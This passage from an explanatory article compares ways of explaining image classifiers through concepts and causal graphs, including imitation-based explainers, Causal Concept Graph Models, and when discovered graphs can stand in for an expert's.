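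On the bird photographs, the more flexible versions imitated the classifier closely, differing from its score by about 0.012 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. However, these versions receive the classifier's score as one of their inputs, so the close match is less impressive than it sounds.

A close match also doesn't identify the right graph. Moreira and colleagues tried graphs from three discovery algorithms, plus one with no arrows between concepts. For the bird classifier, each of the three algorithms supplied the best-performing graph for at least one version of the method, so the best graph depended on a technical choice in the explainer even though the classifier and photographs were the same. The paper also describes calculating "total" effects by changing one concept while leaving the other concept predictions fixed, which taken literally gives a direct effect.

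Dominici and colleagues object to imitation in general, because two models can make the same predictions in different ways. Their Causal Concept Graph Models avoid the problem by making the graph part of the classifier. The model learns which concepts to infer from which others, and its predictions have to follow the graph's arrows. On four data sets, its accuracy was only 0.1 to 2 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's.

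Because the graph is the model's mechanism, cutting a path in it stops one concept from influencing another. In tests, the remaining effect was zero, while the same procedure left 98% to 106% of the effect in two earlier kinds of concept-based model. This result follows from the design, but the guarantee is useful to someone who wants to remove a bias. It requires replacing the classifier, so it doesn't help a doctor who has to explain the one the clinic already uses.

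The learned arrows reflect the model and its training data, and shouldn't be mistaken for facts about people. In one counterfactual from a model trained on celebrity photographs, setting "wearing lipstick" to true also switched on "attractive" and "heavy makeup". Dominici and colleagues state clearly that their graphs are not meant to describe the world.

### Whether these graphs can replace the expert's

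A graph of the model's inference isn't enough to estimate a concept's total effect. For the clinic's model, even a perfect graph of this kind would look the same whether the cough's total effect was 0.54 or 0.30. It would show how the model arrives at its score, which may matter more to a hospital choosing between two classifiers.

A discovered graph of the world is at least the right kind of graph. It can replace the expert's graph when the data happen to include something like the allergy, no hidden cause interferes, and there are enough messages for the tests to be reliable. An analyst can check whether there are enough messages, but usually has to assume that no hidden cause interferes or ask someone who knows the subject.

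Gat and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was "reasonable to assume" that reliance on experts for concepts and graphs would decrease. This has largely happened for concepts, which COAT and the method of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues both find with little human help, although a person may still want to check for any they missed. Progress on the graph's arrows has been more limited. Language models can now draft a graph of familiar relations in minutes, and combining them with data improves the draft, but no automatic method can yet confirm that the result is correct.

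Automatic discovery can greatly reduce the expert's work without eliminating it. In an example from Gat and colleagues, a disease causes both cough and loss of taste, and the cough causes a sore throat. With a large archive of the three symptoms, the PC algorithm would find that loss of taste and sore throat are independent once the cough is held fixed. It would link both to the cough and leave three graphs. In the first, loss of taste causes the cough, which causes the sore throat. The second reverses that chain, and in the third the cough causes both.

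A doctor who knows that coughing doesn't dull the sense of taste can rule out the last two graphs with one answer. The remaining graph is still wrong, because it shows loss of taste causing the cough when a disease causes both. But an analyst who follows it will hold loss of taste fixed and let the sore throat vary, which gives the correct total effect.
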